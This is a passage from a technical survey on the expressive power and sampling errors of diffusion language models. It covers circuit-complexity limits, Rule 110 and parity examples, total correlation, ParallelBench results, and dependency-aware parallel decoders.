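For an input of 100 symbols and a chain of 1,000 tokens, this comes to 1,211,000 cells. The square arises because an autoregressive network computes each position's vector from the text to its left, while the diffusion network uses the whole canvas at every position. To reproduce the autoregressive vectors exactly, the construction gives each prefix of the text its own block of cells, so that later text cannot affect them.

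This figure is an upper bound on the space required, and Svete and Sabharwal say that a better construction may exist. The square is unnecessary if the diffusion network has a causal mask, as an autoregressive network does. It also applies only to exact imitation, since a model that solves the same problem by laying out a circuit needs one cell per gate.

The loss of cached computation is harder to avoid. When an autoregressive model adds a token, the vectors for earlier tokens stay the same because they don't depend on later tokens, so the model can store and reuse what it needs from them. In a diffusion model, a new token can change the vectors at every position, so the network has to recompute them all at every step. In the example above, the autoregressive model computes 1,100 positions once each, while the diffusion model makes 1,000 passes over about 1.2 million positions, or more than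 a billion position updates. Even without the quadratic canvas, it would need about 1.1 million updates. For this reason, Svete and Sabharwal recommend ordinary chain of thought for inherently sequential problems.

### How much depends on the idealisation

The idealised model is more capable than real ones in several ways. This strengthens the negative results, because a trained planner cannot solve a problem that an ideal one cannot solve. The positive results are weaker, because they show only that some setting of the network's weights would work.

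In the parity example, the planner fills eight cells, then four, then two, then one. Many samplers instead fill the same number at every step. Suppose a sampler fills the 15 cells in four steps, at most four at a time, and each pass can compute only one level of the tree. To compute the answer in that time, all eight first-level cells would have to be filled in the first step, but the sampler can fill only four. It will therefore fill cell 15 before the cells it depends on are available, and the answer will be a guess. Filling eight cells per step would work in four steps on a canvas of 32 cells, with 17 of them holding filler. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' general result that reproducing a parallel computation takes a canvas proportional to the number of processors times the number of rounds, which here is eight times four.

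Choosing positions by confidence could work better, but only if the network has learned in training which cells depend on which. Such a network would assign high confidence to a cell's value only once both of its source values were visible. A sampler that filled every cell above a confidence threshold would then follow the right order without a separate planner.

The proofs largely avoid that difficulty by supplying the layout through the positional encodings, the vectors that mark each token's position. In the parity example, cell 11 has to look up cells 5 and 6, and its encoding contains both addresses. Other constructions need quotients and remainders, which a transformer with fixed precision cannot compute, so the encodings supply these too. Svete and Sabharwal defend this as standard practice and note that their encodings depend only on the position and the input length, whereas some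 earlier proofs encode an entire circuit. The defense is reasonable for a theoretical result, but real models do not normally receive such addresses. Svete and colleagues suggest that without rich enough encodings, a model with fixed precision may not gain the expected power from extra rounds. The problem is less serious when precision grows with $\log N$, since the corresponding results then hold even if the model uses the same weights at every input length.

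These constructions don't show that training would find the right weights. Svete and Sabharwal expect the planning in them to be hard to learn, and cite work by Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin on why transformers struggle with functions as sensitive to single-bit changes as parity. They also knew of too few experiments on training masked diffusion models on formal languages to draw practical conclusions.

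Yang and colleagues report an encouraging result for a modified model that can also turn tokens back into masks and delete them. Trained only on two-bit strings, the model determined the parity of much longer strings without error. It did this by masking and deleting bits instead of building a tree. The result shows that a model can learn a general procedure for parity if the available operations make that procedure simple. It does not show that ordinary masked diffusion training leads to the tree procedure.

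The theorems are also about recognition, in which the model receives a complete string and decides whether it belongs to the language. Generating a new string in the language can take many more steps. Svete and Sabharwal cite a proof by Guhao Feng and colleagues that for some regular languages the number of sampling steps must grow in proportion to the length of the string, because the model samples the tokens within a step independently. Writing a program with correctly matched brackets is generation, so the favourable result for recognition does not show how quickly diffusion can do it.

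Finally, these results are asymptotic, whereas real inputs have a fixed size. Sixteen steps of a 32-layer network apply 512 layers in sequence. If each layer could compute one level of the parity tree, the model would have enough depth for $2^{512}$ bits, so the theorem that a constant number of steps is insufficient for parity does not limit the model in practice at that scale. But the same model would run out of depth after 512 rounds of repeated squaring, even if each layer could compute a full squaring.

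A model may run out of canvas positions before it runs out of depth. "Polynomial size" includes $N^3$, which is a billion positions for an input of 1,000 symbols, and Svete and colleagues note that existing constructions do not establish the minimum padding a given problem needs. A canvas of 256 positions, the size Google uses for DiffusionGemma, can hold the explicit parity tree for at most 257 bits.

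## When extra denoising steps add serial computation and when they do not

In Svete and Sabharwal's analysis, a masked diffusion model gains computing power as it takes more steps. In the paper that proposes the serial scaling hypothesis, Liu and colleagues prove that a diffusion model with a TC0 network can solve only problems in TC0, even with infinitely many steps. The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about how accurate the network is and what it can leave on the canvas for the next step. If Liu and colleagues' result held for every diffusion model, none could predict Rule 110 or evaluate a deep circuit, however long it ran, unless these problems turned out to have shortcuts.

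### A proof that more steps add nothing

The theorem concerns continuous diffusion, the kind common in image generators, where the noise consists of random numbers instead of mask symbols. The model represents its output as a vector $x_0$, and a fixed rule turns the finished vector into tokens. To make training examples, developers mix the vector with noise:

$$x_t = \sqrt{1-\sigma_t^2}\;x_0 + \sigma_t z$$

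Here $z$ is Gaussian noise, and $\sigma_t$ ranges from almost 0 for a nearly clean vector to almost 1 for nearly pure noise. The network takes the problem and a noisy vector as input and learns to estimate the score, which is the direction that increases the noisy vector's probability density fastest (formally, the gradient of the log density). To generate an output, the model starts from pure noise and takes $T$ steps guided by the estimated score.

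Liu and colleagues build on a result by Gen Li and Yuling Yan, which bounds the gap between the distribution the model samples from and the one it should reproduce:

$$\text{gap} \;\le\; c\left(\frac{d\,(\log T)^3}{T} + \varepsilon\sqrt{\log T}\right)$$

The first term is the error from taking a finite number of steps, and the second is the error from the network's mistakes. The constant $c$ is the same for all problems, and $\varepsilon$ is the network's average error in estimating the score. The intrinsic dimension of the set of correct outputs, $d$, measures how freely those outputs can vary.

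The bound does not include the problem's length. If $c$ and $d$ were both 1 and the network made no mistakes, the bound would be 0.98 at 100 steps and 0.33 at 1,000. A thousand steps would give a correct output at least two-thirds of the time, whether the problem had a hundred symbols or a hundred million. So a model that can solve the problem with unlimited steps can nearly solve it with a constant number.

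The rest of the proof turns this sampler into a circuit. A constant number of passes through a TC0 network still has constant depth. The resulting circuit uses random noise and is sometimes wrong, so Liu and colleagues run many copies of it with different random seeds and take a majority vote. The chance that the vote is wrong on a given input falls exponentially with the number of copies. With a vocabulary of $v$ tokens there are $v^n$ inputs of length $n$, so once the number of copies grows in proportion to $n$, a random choice of seeds has a better than zero chance of being right on all of them. At least one choice of seeds must therefore work for every input, and a designer could build those seeds into the circuit permanently. (The paper's formula for the number of copies leaves out the factor $n$, but the circuit stays polynomial in size with the factor restored.)

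This argument shows that good seeds exist but not how to find them, which might take exponential time. The theorem therefore places the problem in non-uniform TC0, the version of the class that does not require a simple machine to be able to generate the circuits. To conclude that diffusion cannot solve a P-complete problem, we must assume that such problems lie outside this larger class too. Most theorists would accept that assumption, but it is stronger than the one the paper states, which is only that P contains problems outside NC.

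### What an accurate network already knows

Much of the theorem's force comes from its requirement that the network estimate the score accurately. Take a problem with a single correct output $x_0$. The exact score at a noisy vector $x$ is then

$$\frac{\sqrt{1-\sigma_t^2}\;x_0 - x}{\sigma_t^2}$$

If the input vector $x$ is all zeros, the score is a multiple of $x_0$. A network that computes the score exactly can therefore give the answer in one pass, and the later steps only move the vector to that answer. No TC0 network can therefore compute the score exactly for a problem outside TC0.

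When several outputs are correct, the score points towards a weighted average of them, and the model may need more steps to settle on one. The bound still holds in this case, and for networks with small errors, as long as $d$ stays fixed. The extra steps then help select one of the correct outputs, but they do not let the model perform a long calculation that the network could not do.

Liu and colleagues name two exceptions. One is a problem for which the intrinsic dimension $d$ grows with the input, which longer outputs alone do not guarantee. The intrinsic dimension measures how fast the number of small balls needed to cover a set grows as the balls shrink. Covering a square takes four times as many balls when their radius is halved, so a square has dimension two even inside a space with 300 coordinates. A single point has dimension zero, so if each input has exactly one correct output,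 $d$ is zero even when that output fills a million positions.

The argument can therefore still apply to a long canvas with room for working. (The formal theorem also limits the size of the output vector, which a growing canvas would exceed unless its values were scaled down, but the one-pass argument for exact scores does not need that limit.) Free-form reasoning is different because a model can phrase the same solution in many ways, and $d$ may grow with the length of the reasoning. The bound then no longer guarantees that a few steps are enough, but as Liu and colleagues point out, this does not mean that the model can solve inherently sequential problems.

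The other exception is a network with a large score error. With $c$ equal to 1, an average error of 0.2 makes the second term 0.53 at 1,000 steps, which is above the proof's limit of one half. The term keeps growing with more steps. Liu and colleagues expect large score errors when training goes badly, when the network is too small, or when developers train it for something other than score matching.

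However, the exception covers more than faulty models. The theorem also implies that if a problem lies outside non-uniform TC0 and $d$ is fixed, every TC0 network must have a large score error on it, however well trained. The sampler might then produce nonsense, or it might reach the right answer by a method that has little to do with score matching. The theorem rules out neither. Liu and colleagues' summary, that diffusion models with TC0 networks are provably unable to solve inherently sequential problems in general, is therefore too broad.

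### Perfect diffusion and bad diffusion

*Perfect diffusion is TC0* (Liu, 2025) proves that a model with an exact score network stays in TC0, and that a model with no accuracy requirement can carry out any computation.

The second proof simulates a counter machine, a very simple computer with a short program and a few registers that each hold a whole number. An instruction can check whether registers are zero, add or subtract one, and jump to another line. Given enough time, counter machines can still compute anything that an ordinary computer can.

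Liu builds the machine like a pinball table. The diffusion model denoises a vector that gives the position of a ball. Some coordinates hold the registers, one holds the current line of the program, and one gives the ball's paths room to pass one another. The network supplies a force that keeps the ball on a path from each state of the machine to the next. An instruction such as "if register 1 is zero, add one to register 2 and go to line 23, otherwise go to line 33" becomes two paths, one from the positions where register 1 is zero and one from the positions where it is not.

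Random noise could knock the ball out of its groove, but widening the tracks makes this rapidly less likely. The required width grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the distance travelled, so tracks for a trillion units of travel need to be only about 40 percent wider than tracks for a million.

The pinball machine shows that diffusion sampling has no built-in limit on computation, but it would be an impractical way to compute. Counter machines store their data as very large numbers, so simulating an ordinary machine that uses $m$ cells of memory can take a number of steps exponential in $m$. The ball also needs unlimited space. The network is "bad" only in the sense that it does not match the score of any distribution, and the machine can still get every answer right.

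Real networks are somewhere in between. Liu conjectured that the TC0 limit would extend to networks that are good but not perfect, and Liu and colleagues later proved a version of this for small errors and fixed $d$. The question is still open for networks ranging from moderately inaccurate to unconstrained.

*Coevolutionary Continuous Discrete Diffusion* (2025) claims, by analogy with looped transformers, that continuous diffusion language models can reach a higher class, TC1, which allows threshold circuits of logarithmic depth. This need not contradict the TC0 theorem, because a claim about expressive power requires only that some setting of the weights reaches TC1, and those weights may not match any score function.

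### Perfect prediction in masked diffusion

A proof about Gaussian noise does not directly apply to most diffusion language models, because they use masks. Svete and Sabharwal prove a counterpart for masked diffusion. If the sampler picks positions uniformly at random and the network gives exactly the right probabilities for every masked position on every possible canvas, the model cannot compute anything outside AC0, or outside TC0 for the more precise kind of network that TC0 describes.

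Suppose the canvas has a thousand positions and the last one holds the answer. The sampler may pick that position first, while all the others are still masked. The network must then get the answer from the input alone in a single pass, which cannot compute anything beyond AC0.

Perfect prediction would be enough to prove this without random order, because a network that predicts every position perfectly can answer in one pass whatever the sampler does. Random order matters because it gives a reason to require perfect prediction. If any position may come up at any time, the network has to be able to predict all of them. If the sampler follows a sensible order, the network needs to be right only on the canvases that order produces, and each of those may pose an easy problem.

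Svete and Sabharwal drop both assumptions in their own model, which is why its extra steps add power. They object persuasively to the earlier style of analysis, since it makes little sense to study how a model solves a problem in stages while requiring that it could have solved every stage, including the last, at the outset.

### Rule 110 on different canvases

Rule 110 shows how these assumptions fit together. Its eight-entry table sets a cell to 0 if the cell and both its neighbours are 1, or if the cell and its right-hand neighbour are both 0, and to 1 otherwise. Suppose the first row is 000001, every cell beyond the edges is 0, and the task is to find the third cell of row 6.

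If the canvas holds only the answer, a masked diffusion model has one mask to fill, so it takes one useful step, and the network must do all five updates in that pass. A continuous model can take a thousand steps, but they all adjust a single number, perhaps from 0.4 to 0.1 to 0.01 as it settles on 0. If the model approximates the score well, the intermediate values are noisy versions of the final answer, so they cannot also record row 3 or row 4. This hardly matters for six rows, because a 32-layer network could plausibly do five updates in one pass. For a thousand rows, the network would need a shortcut that probably does not exist.

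Now give the model a canvas with room for every row, and let the sampler fill one row at a time.

| Row | Contents | When the model writes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 0 0 0 0 1 | Given as input |
| 2 | 0 0 0 0 1 1 | Step 1 |
| 3 | 0 0 0 1 1 1 | Step 2 |
| 4 | 0 0 1 1 0 1 | Step 3 |
| 5 | 0 1 1 1 1 1 | Step 4 |
| 6 | 1 1 0 0 0 1 | Step 5 |

The network applies the same small table at every step. For example, the third cell of row 6 is 0 because the three cells above it are all 1. A network of fixed depth can compute any number of rows this way, as long as the canvas and the number of steps grow with the number of rows. To compute one cell in row 1,000, it needs 999 steps and a canvas of 998,001 cells, counting only the cells that affect the answer.

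The same canvas is much less useful if the sampler fills it in random order. When the sampler fills one cell at a time, it fills the answer cell after all three cells directly above it only a quarter of the time, and the same is true of each of those cells and the three above it. A perfect network would still be right, but it would not need the other rows anyway. A network that has learned only the eight-entry table would often guess, and in standard masked diffusion a wrong guess stays on the canvas.

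The apparent contradiction comes from comparing two different canvases. On the answer-only canvas, extra steps refine a value without building on any earlier row, whereas on the full canvas, with a suitable order, each step computes something the next one needs. The theorems that limit diffusion to one pass's worth of computation also apply to the full canvas if the network predicts perfectly, but no fixed-depth network is likely to predict a thousand rows of Rule 110 perfectly.

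### When the order matters

Extra denoising steps seem to add serial depth only if the model can store partial results between steps. If nothing new carries over from one step to the next, the next pass starts from the same information as the last. Whether the model must also be able to choose the order in which it writes those results depends on whether it can change what it has already written.

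Suppose the model begins with random bits in rows 2 to 6 and rewrites all of them at every step, using the current contents of the row above. After the first step, row 2 is correct and the others may be wrong. After the second, row 3 is also correct, because the model has now computed it from a correct row 2. By the fifth step the whole canvas is correct, although the sampler never chose an order. It would need one only if it could write each position just once. Rewriting a random half of the cells at each step would also work eventually, because a cell stays correct once the model rewrites it after the three cells above it are correct.

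A model that can overwrite could keep a single row of six cells and replace it five times. This would be very strange behaviour for ordinary diffusion training. Just before the final step, the canvas would hold row 5, which matches the answer, row 6, in only two of six cells, while random bits would match three on average. In Liu's terms this is bad diffusion, but it computes the right row with little storage and no wasted steps.

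The store can be even smaller. Suppose the input is a list of permutations of five objects, and each of five tokens records the position of one object. At step $t$, the network reads the $t$-th permutation from the input and updates the tokens. The final tokens give the combined effect of the whole list, and computing this is a problem believed to lie outside TC0. The model needs one step per permutation, but its canvas stays at five tokens however long the list is.

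This example bears on another of Liu's conjectures, that discrete diffusion models stay in TC0 however good their networks are, because a finite set of states can hold only a limited amount of information. The conjecture looks too strong if the number of steps can grow and the network can overwrite tokens freely. It may still hold for samplers whose noise schedule limits how often a token can change. Svete and Sabharwal's results avoid the finite-state limit in a different way, by letting the canvas grow, which increases the number of possible states.

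Partial results can also be stored in forms other than tokens. In the pinball machine, the ball's coordinates hold them, and some recent designs pass self-conditioning vectors between steps alongside the text.

A model also has to learn to use its storage, but training does not directly reward this. It rewards predicting every hidden token, including those the network cannot compute in one pass. A sampler that fills the most confident positions first may still find a useful order, because a network that has learned the eight-entry table but cannot compute five rows ahead in one pass should be nearly certain about row 2 and very uncertain about row 6. A perfect predictor would not have this uncertainty about distant cells, but the uncertainty causes the sampler to fill them later. The method fails if the network's confidence is unjustified, for example because it learned a shortcut that usually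 gave the right value in training.

### Does quality stop improving after a few steps?

Liu and colleagues argue that their theorem matches practice because diffusion models converge quickly. They cite one study in which image quality levelled off at 300 steps, and another in which depth estimation (judging how far away objects in a picture are) worked about as well with 5 steps as with 100. In a third study, perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, was similar at 32 and 1,024 steps. They also note that developers can retrain image models to need only one to four steps without losing much quality.

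The figures for language are not quite settled. In the solo paper, Liu cites the same study, by Jacob Austin and colleagues, but says that perplexity was similar at 10 and 1,024 steps. That study and the 300-step result for images date from 2021, and the depth-estimation result is from 2024. Diffusion language models have changed a great deal since 2021.

A more serious problem is that none of these measurements tests long chains of reasoning. If a task needs little serial computation, results will level off after a few steps even if the model could use more steps on other tasks. Judging distances in a photograph is probably such a task, since networks can do it well in a single pass. A plateau on this kind of task therefore does not show that the model cannot use extra steps.

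Perplexity is especially insensitive because it averages over every token. Suppose only the final answer, a single token, is hard to predict in a 500-token solution. If extra steps raised that token's probability from 10 percent to 100 percent, the model would go from usually wrong to always right, but perplexity over the whole text would fall by less than half a percent, which would barely show on a plot of perplexity against steps.

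Sudoku provides some evidence closer to reasoning. Liu reports that Christopher Wewer and colleagues had a diffusion model fill in puzzles and found that denoising all the digits together worked on easy puzzles but failed on difficult ones. Accuracy improved when the model denoised fewer digits at a time, and was best with one. We would expect this if finished digits serve as partial results for later steps. However, denoising fewer digits at a time also reduces clashes between digits chosen together, so the improvement may not come from greater serial depth.

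Liu calls for controlled experiments and predicts that, beyond some threshold, extra steps will do little for problems in TC0 but will continue to help on harder ones. The second half of this prediction does not follow from the theorem about perfect diffusion, because the theorem implies that a model with an exact score cannot solve any problem outside TC0, however many steps it takes. If a trained model did keep improving on such problems, this would suggest it was using its steps in a way the theorem's assumptions rule out.

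Rule 110 would be a good test case. Researchers could train the same network on canvases that hold only the answer and on canvases that hold every row, then vary the numbers of rows and denoising steps independently. If storage and order matter as described here, accuracy on long runs should rise with the number of steps only on the full canvas, and only when the sampler fills the rows in order or can revise them. The gains should end once the model has enough steps to work through all the rows, which could be fewer than one step per row if the network learns to compute several updates in one pass.

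## Errors from choosing dependent tokens at the same time

When a diffusion model takes more denoising steps, it writes fewer tokens in each one, which reduces joint-sampling error, a kind of error unrelated to serial depth. Asadov, Kayumov and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *How Much Dependency Can a Marginal Rule See?*. Two masked positions should read either "New York" or "Los Angeles", with equal probability. The network correctly gives "New" and "Los" a 50 percent chance each at the first position, and "York" and "Angeles" the same at the second. But the sampler draws the two words separately, so half the time it writes "New Angeles" or "Los York", and it would do so just as often with a deeper network.

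### Total correlation

Let $p$ be the distribution that the text should follow, and $p_i$ its marginal at position $i$, meaning the probabilities for that token alone given what is already on the canvas. Let $q_i$ be the network's prediction for the same token. A model that fills every position in one step samples from the product of the $q_i$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far this product is from $p$, and is zero only if they match:

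$$\sum_y p(y)\,\log_2\frac{p(y)}{\prod_i q_i(y_i)} \;=\; \Big[\sum_i H(Y_i) - H(Y)\Big] \;+\; \sum_i \mathrm{KL}(p_i \,\|\, q_i)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, or uncertainty in bits. Splitting the logarithm gives the right-hand side, because the average of $\log_2 p(y)$ is $-H(Y)$ and the average of $-\log_2 q_i(y_i)$ is $H(Y_i)$ plus the KL divergence between $p_i$ and $q_i$.

The bracket is the total correlation, the sum of the single-token entropies minus the joint entropy. If the network's marginals are exact, the last sum is zero and the error equals the total correlation, which is the lowest error any set of separate predictions can achieve. In the city example, each word has one bit of entropy and so does the pair, so the total correlation is $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$ bit.

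*ParallelBench* (Kang, Galim and colleagues, 2025) extends the formula to several steps by adding up the total correlation within each step, given the tokens already in place. It proves that if the sampler groups positions optimally, the minimum error never rises as the number of steps grows, and it reaches zero when the model writes one token at a time.

### High dependence, low depth, and the reverse

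Suppose a model must write $n$ bits that are all equal, with all zeros and all ones equally likely. Each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the marginals are easy to compute. If the model samples every bit independently in one step, they come out equal with probability $2 \cdot 2^{-n} = 2^{-(n-1)}$, which is 1 in 128 for eight bits. The total correlation of the target distribution is $n-1$ bits. Two steps are still enough for any $n$, because the model can write one bit and then copy it to the other positions.

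Repeated squaring is the opposite case. The starting number and the modulus determine the remainder after a million squarings, so the answer has no entropy and the total correlation among its digits is zero. A model with exact marginals could write all the digits in one step. But each exact marginal puts probability 1 on the correct digit, so computing the marginals means doing the whole calculation.

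A network that can only guess a 1,000-bit remainder, giving each bit a probability of one half, has an error of 1,000 bits, all from the last term of the formula. Writing 1,000 equal bits in one step gives an error of 999 bits, all from the bracket. Extra layers would not reduce the error on the equal bits, and writing the remainder one bit at a time would reduce its error only if the tokens written along the way recorded partial results.

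### Fluent text and correct text

In *Theoretical Benefit and Limitation of Diffusion Language Model*, Feng, Geng and colleagues (2025) studied how many steps masked diffusion needs to keep such errors rare. They considered two simple kinds of language. In an n-gram language, each token depends only on the $n-1$ tokens before it. In a hidden Markov model, an unseen state changes from token to token and sets each token's probabilities. They assumed that the network's predictions are close to the true marginals on every canvas and that the sampler picks positions at random.

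A theorem for n-gram languages shows that a number of steps of order $(n-1)/\varepsilon^n$ brings perplexity close to the best possible value, however long the text is. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means a smaller gap but requires more steps. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and ignoring a constant factor, the number of steps is 100 if each token depends on one earlier token and 30,000 if it depends on three. The theorem covers only texts with more tokens than steps.

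Feng and colleagues also prove a result about whole sequences, where a sequence counts as wrong if it could never occur in the target language. For some hidden Markov model with 16 symbols, the number of steps has to grow in proportion to the length of the text. If the number of steps is only a certain small fraction of the length, more than half of the generated sequences are wrong, whatever the masking schedule. This is a worst case, and other languages may need far fewer steps.

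A rough calculation shows how both results can be true. Suppose two tokens can clash only if they are neighbours and the sampler fills them in the same step. If a model fills 1,000 positions in 100 steps of ten, an average of nine neighbouring pairs share a step. For 10,000 positions in 100 steps, the average is 99. The share of tokens at risk stays at about 1 percent, so perplexity hardly changes, but the chance that the whole text contains no clash becomes tiny. To keep the average at nine pairs, the longer text needs 1,000 steps.

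Feng and colleagues found the same pattern in small transformers trained on artificial languages, with sequences of up to 512 tokens. About 64 steps were enough to match the perplexity of an autoregressive model, but the share of invalid sequences fell much more slowly. The autoregressive model produced no invalid sequences, while the parallel models still produced some at 2,048 steps. Even with four times as many steps as tokens, neighbouring tokens could be generated in the same step because the sampler assigned tokens to steps at random. Imperfect training may also have contributed to the errors.

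On real text, a diffusion model needed only 32 steps to write 1,024 tokens as fluently as GPT-2 medium, an autoregressive model of similar size. But on the grade-school math problems in GSM8K, the accuracy of a 1.1-billion-parameter diffusion model dropped sharply when it used fewer steps than there were tokens in the sequence. The theory predicts this, but the result does not isolate the effect of joint-sampling error, because using fewer steps also reduces serial depth.

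### Choosing the order and the schedule

The linear lower bound applies when the sampler picks positions at random, but a deliberate order can do much better on some languages. Feng and colleagues' proof for n-gram languages uses the fact that $n-1$ known tokens in a row make the tokens on one side independent of those on the other. If each token depends only on the one before it, a sampler could write the middle token of a 1,023-token text, then the middle of each half, then of each quarter, and finish in ten steps. With exact marginals, it would make no joint-sampling error.

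This order may fail for a hidden Markov model. The visible tokens may not reveal the hidden state, and in that case no run of them makes the tokens on its two sides independent. But if the canvas has room, the model can write the hidden states first, in the same halving order, and then write all the visible tokens in one more step.

Even when the sampler picks positions at random, the number it fills at each step affects the error. *Breaking AR's Sampling Bottleneck* (2025) gave an early general bound on this error based on mutual information, the number of bits that tokens carry about one another. *Optimal Inference Schedules for Masked Diffusion Models* (Chen, Cong and Li, 2025) later gave an exact formula, which uses the average information that a given number of random positions reveal about another random position. When a step fills several positions together, the error is the total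 information the sampler would have gained by filling them one at a time. For example, if a text is equally likely to be 1,000 zeros or 1,000 ones, filling 500 positions in the first step gives an error of 499 bits, because all but one of those positions miss one bit of information. Filling a single position first gives zero error, because that bit determines the rest.

Chen and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed error, the number of steps needed grows no faster than $\log n$ times the smaller of the total correlation and the dual total correlation. The dual total correlation is the joint entropy minus the total uncertainty that remains when each token is predicted from all the others. For 1,000 equal bits, the total correlation is 999 but the dual total correlation is only 1, so the bound correctly implies that a few steps are enough.

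To use this result, a developer needs a rough estimate of one of the two quantities. Chen and colleagues prove that a sampler can't always find a safe schedule from the network's predictions alone. In some error-correcting codes, the symbols look random until a certain number are in place, and those determine the rest. Without this number, a sampler may fill too many positions at once, with no sign of the problem in the network's predictions. *Transformer-Based Masked Diffusion Models Provably Learn Distributions with Latent Structure* (2026) restates the bounds with schedules that depend only on the length of the text and the number of steps, but the remaining error still depends on the text.

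The number of passes needed can also depend on the type of noise. *Parallelism, critical windows, and separations among diffusion language models* (2026) proves that diffusion with random tokens or Gaussian noise instead of masks can also sample in a number of passes that scales with the dual total correlation. For one artificial family of distributions over $d$ positions, these methods need about $\sqrt{d}$ passes, while masked diffusion can need about $d$ if its predictions are slightly inaccurate.

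All of these bounds assume accurate marginals and leave out the computation needed to obtain them. For repeated squaring, the bounds would allow a single step.

### Making the random choices first

Intermediate text can remove joint-sampling error. In the circuit construction by Jiang and colleagues, each random bit has its own cell on the canvas, and the cells already written determine everything else. The random bits are independent, so the model can sample them all at once. For example, to put a queue of customers in random order, a model could write a random number next to each name and then list the names in order of their numbers. Barring ties, no name can appear twice, and sorting needs little depth.

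If there is no room for such working, letting the model revise tokens may help. Jiang and colleagues consider the task of generating a random string of $n$ bits with an even number of ones, on a canvas of exactly $n$ cells. The total correlation is only one bit. With exact marginals, two steps would be enough, because the model could write $n-1$ random bits in the first step and the bit that makes the count even in the second. But that last bit is the parity of all the others, which an AC0 network cannot compute. They prove that with such a network, standard masked diffusion cannot generate these strings in any constant number of steps, even if another AC0 circuit chooses the order.

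A model that can revise needs only two steps. It first writes $n-1$ random bits followed by a 0. In the second step, it keeps the first bit and replaces each later bit with 1 if it differed from the bit to its left and 0 if it matched, so 1100 becomes 1010. Each 1 in the new string marks a place where the old string switched value, counting from an imaginary 0 before the first bit. Because the old string also ends in 0, it switches an even number of times, so the new string has an even number of ones. Revision avoids the depth obstacle in this task because the model never has to count the ones.

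### ParallelBench

Kang and colleagues built ParallelBench to test whether trained models make these errors on tasks that people find easy. Ten of its 17 tasks involve a queue of customers, five involve writing and two are puzzles. They could calculate the total correlation exactly for several of the queue tasks. The table gives results for LLaDA 1.5, an updated version of LLaDA, with queues of three to six customers.

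| Task | Total correlation | Accuracy as the model writes more tokens per step |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the queue | 0 | Stays near 100% |
| Replace the customer at a given place | 0 | Starts below 50% but stays stable |
| Replace any one customer | Below 1.44 bits for any length | Starts near 100% and falls quickly |
| Shuffle the queue | Grows without limit | Starts near 100% and falls to zero even faster |

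The figures for shuffling follow from counting. Even an ideal model that writes all six names in one step produces a valid order only $6!/6^6$, or 1.5 percent, of the time. Writing two names per step raises this to 31 percent.

Fine-tuning helped separate the two sources of error. After Kang and colleagues trained LLaDA 1.5 on the queue tasks, its accuracy at replacing the customer at a given place rose to nearly 100 percent and stayed high when it wrote many tokens at once, so its original failures on that task came from poor predictions. Training also brought accuracy on the other tasks close to 100 percent with one token per step, but accuracy at replacing any one customer and at shuffling still fell with more tokens per step. This is good evidence that the remaining errors came from sampling dependent tokens together.

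Mercury, Inception's commercial diffusion model, showed a similar weakness on queues of five to twenty customers. It was almost perfect at reversing the queue, which has only one correct answer, but its accuracy at shuffling dropped sharply as the queue grew. Autoregressive models did better at shuffling than at reversing. In the writing tasks, LLaDA 1.5 made almost no grammatical errors with one token per step. With more tokens per step, errors increased least when it paraphrased a given sentence and most when it had to build a sentence from a few unrelated words, where the choice of one word affects many others.

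Chain of thought reduced the damage but used eight times as many output tokens, which cancels much of the gain from generating them in parallel. Two methods of remasking tokens without retraining the model gave no improvement on the queue tasks. This result doesn't contradict Jiang and colleagues, who prove only that a suitable remasking rule exists for the tasks they study. The benchmark is limited because most of its outputs are short and the queue tasks are artificial.

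### Decoders that estimate dependence

Most samplers use confidence to decide which tokens to write together. This is reasonable for small groups, because nearly certain tokens have little entropy and a few of them cannot have much total correlation. But the uncertainty adds up over many tokens. When a model must replace any one of 20 customers, an ideal network gives each customer a 95 percent chance of staying. A sampler that writes the most likely token wherever confidence exceeds 90 percent will therefore copy all 20 names and fail to make the replacement.

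Confidence also cannot distinguish some sets of dependent tokens from independent ones. As Asadov and colleagues point out, four independent fair coins have the same marginals as four coins of which exactly two must land heads, but the total correlation is zero for the first set and 1.4 bits for the second. They measured total correlation in blocks of four neighbouring tokens in four open diffusion models. For three of the models, the average was about 1.7 bits with text on both sides of the block and about 5 bits when everything after it was masked. The best estimate from the marginals alone was typically off by about one bit, which is accurate enough to be useful when much of the text is still masked, but is a large error when the average is only 1.7 bits.

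Several decoders from 2026 estimate the dependence between tokens more directly. Ringel, Ali and Romano (2026), in *Dependency-Guided Parallel Decoding in Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, train a small extra network to predict how much revealing one masked token would change the prediction for another. The decoder starts with the leftmost masked position, then adds the high-confidence positions that depend least on those already chosen, and stops before the total dependence exceeds a set limit. On Dream-7B, an open diffusion model, this made generation 1.7 to 2.2 times faster, and accuracy matched or exceeded that of the methods they compared it with.

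The budget provably limits the joint-sampling error if the estimates are exact and several tokens together never influence another token more than the sum of their separate influences. Bit strings with an even number of ones violate the second condition. Any two bits in a long string are independent, but all the other bits together determine any given bit. A confidence filter would prevent the error in this case because each bit starts with a 50 percent chance of being one, but it might not in less extreme cases.

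*DAPD* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's own attention weights instead of training an extra network. Its decoder links pairs of masked positions that attend strongly to each other, then fills a set of positions with no links between them. In a small test with known dependencies, a dependent pair had a higher attention score than an independent pair about 93 percent of the time.

Oved and Wolf (2026), in *Measured Coupling for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models*, measure how filling in one token changes the model's confidence in others. For each of the 12 masked positions where LLaDA is most confident, their decoder temporarily fills in the predicted token and recomputes the other masked positions in the same block of 20. A fall in confidence in another token means that writing both together is risky, while a rise means that the tokens support each other, so the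 decoder is more likely to write both. These trials run inside the ordinary pass, so they add computation but hardly any extra passes. The table shows the results for LLaDA-8B on GSM8K.

| Method | Average steps | Accuracy | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token per step | 256 | 77.9% | 32.4 |
| Confidence above 90 percent | 78.5 | 78.2% | 10.0 |
| Penalty for similar predictions | 65.4 | 76.6% | 8.1 |
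| Measured effects (Oved and Wolf) | 40.1 | 76.3% | 5.9 |

The simple confidence threshold removes more than two-thirds of the steps without losing accuracy. Oved and Wolf's method halves the remaining steps but lowers accuracy by about two percentage points. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, their method averages 48 steps and reaches 31.2 percent accuracy, compared with 33.8 percent for one token per step.

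### Why better grouping does not shorten a sequential calculation

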